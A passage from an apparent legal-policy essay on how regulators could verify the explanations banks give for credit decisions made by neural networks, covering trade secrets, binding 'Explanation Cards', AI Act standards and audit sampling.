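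Margoni and King's proposal concerns the summaries of training data that developers of general-purpose models must publish, but its principles would also suit a lender. EU law requires a trade secret to be secret, valuable because it is secret, and well guarded. The bank could probably show that its network's weights meet this test, but it would struggle to show that the applicant's own postcode does. Margoni and King warn that a shortage of administrative capacity could become the bottleneck. Their approach also solves only the problem of secrecy. An authority that has seen the whole network still has to decide which of a hundred true counterfactuals the bank should have sent.

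### Binding the bank to what it says

Explanation Cards address part of that problem. If the bank states on its card that any balance above $15,000 would also have been enough, the authority can test balances of $16,000, $20,000 and $50,000, and a single refusal proves the card wrong. The bank can still choose its explanation, but it has to stand by what a reader may infer from it. However, a truthful card about balances would not mention postcodes, so a law or regulator would have to prescribe some of the questions, such as whether changing the postcode alone would have changed the decision.

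Technical standards could narrow the choice further by fixing the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group in advance. The bank could not then switch the comparison group to applicants under 35 just because the result looked better. It would still choose the network, which also affects the explanation, but choosing a worse network just to get more convenient letters would be costly.

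European standards bodies are developing standards for the AI Act, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act. Söderlund expects these bodies to play a decisive role in defining what "sufficiently transparent" means, and notes that many scholars object to giving private organizations so much power. Under the definition in the ISO/IEC draft, an explanation may state sufficient grounds that the system never relied on. If a standard adopted that definition, a bank could meet the standard with a letter that misleads the applicant.

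### What an authority could check in practice

Some duties are much easier to check than others.

| Duty | How an authority could check it | Practicable? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the applicant with specific reasons | Read the letter | Yes |
| Show her the data used | Compare it with the bank's records | Yes |
| Give a true counterfactual | Run the altered application through the network | Yes, with access to the same version |
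| Keep to the limits stated on a card | Run many applications and look for an exception | Partly, since tests can miss exceptions |
| Name the principal reasons | Repeat the calculation | Only if a rule fixes the method |
| Avoid discrimination | Compare outcomes, vary suspect inputs and examine design records | Partly, and at greater cost |
| Make the system "sufficiently transparent" | Apply a technical standard | Not reliably until a standard defines it |

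The authority could check counterfactuals with few staff. If 5% of a bank's letters contain a false counterfactual, a random sample of 60 letters has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Each check requires little more than running one altered application. A duty to name the "main" reasons would be harder to enforce, because without an agreed method the authority and the bank could argue indefinitely about a single letter.

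Legislators who want enforceable explanations should therefore require statements that an examiner can prove false, give the examiner access to the network, and make someone keep its old versions. The AI Act's high-risk requirements include keeping logs, but a log entry for the decision to refuse the applicant does not let anyone rerun her application with a different postcode. For that, the bank or the software company has to keep the version of the network used in that decision.
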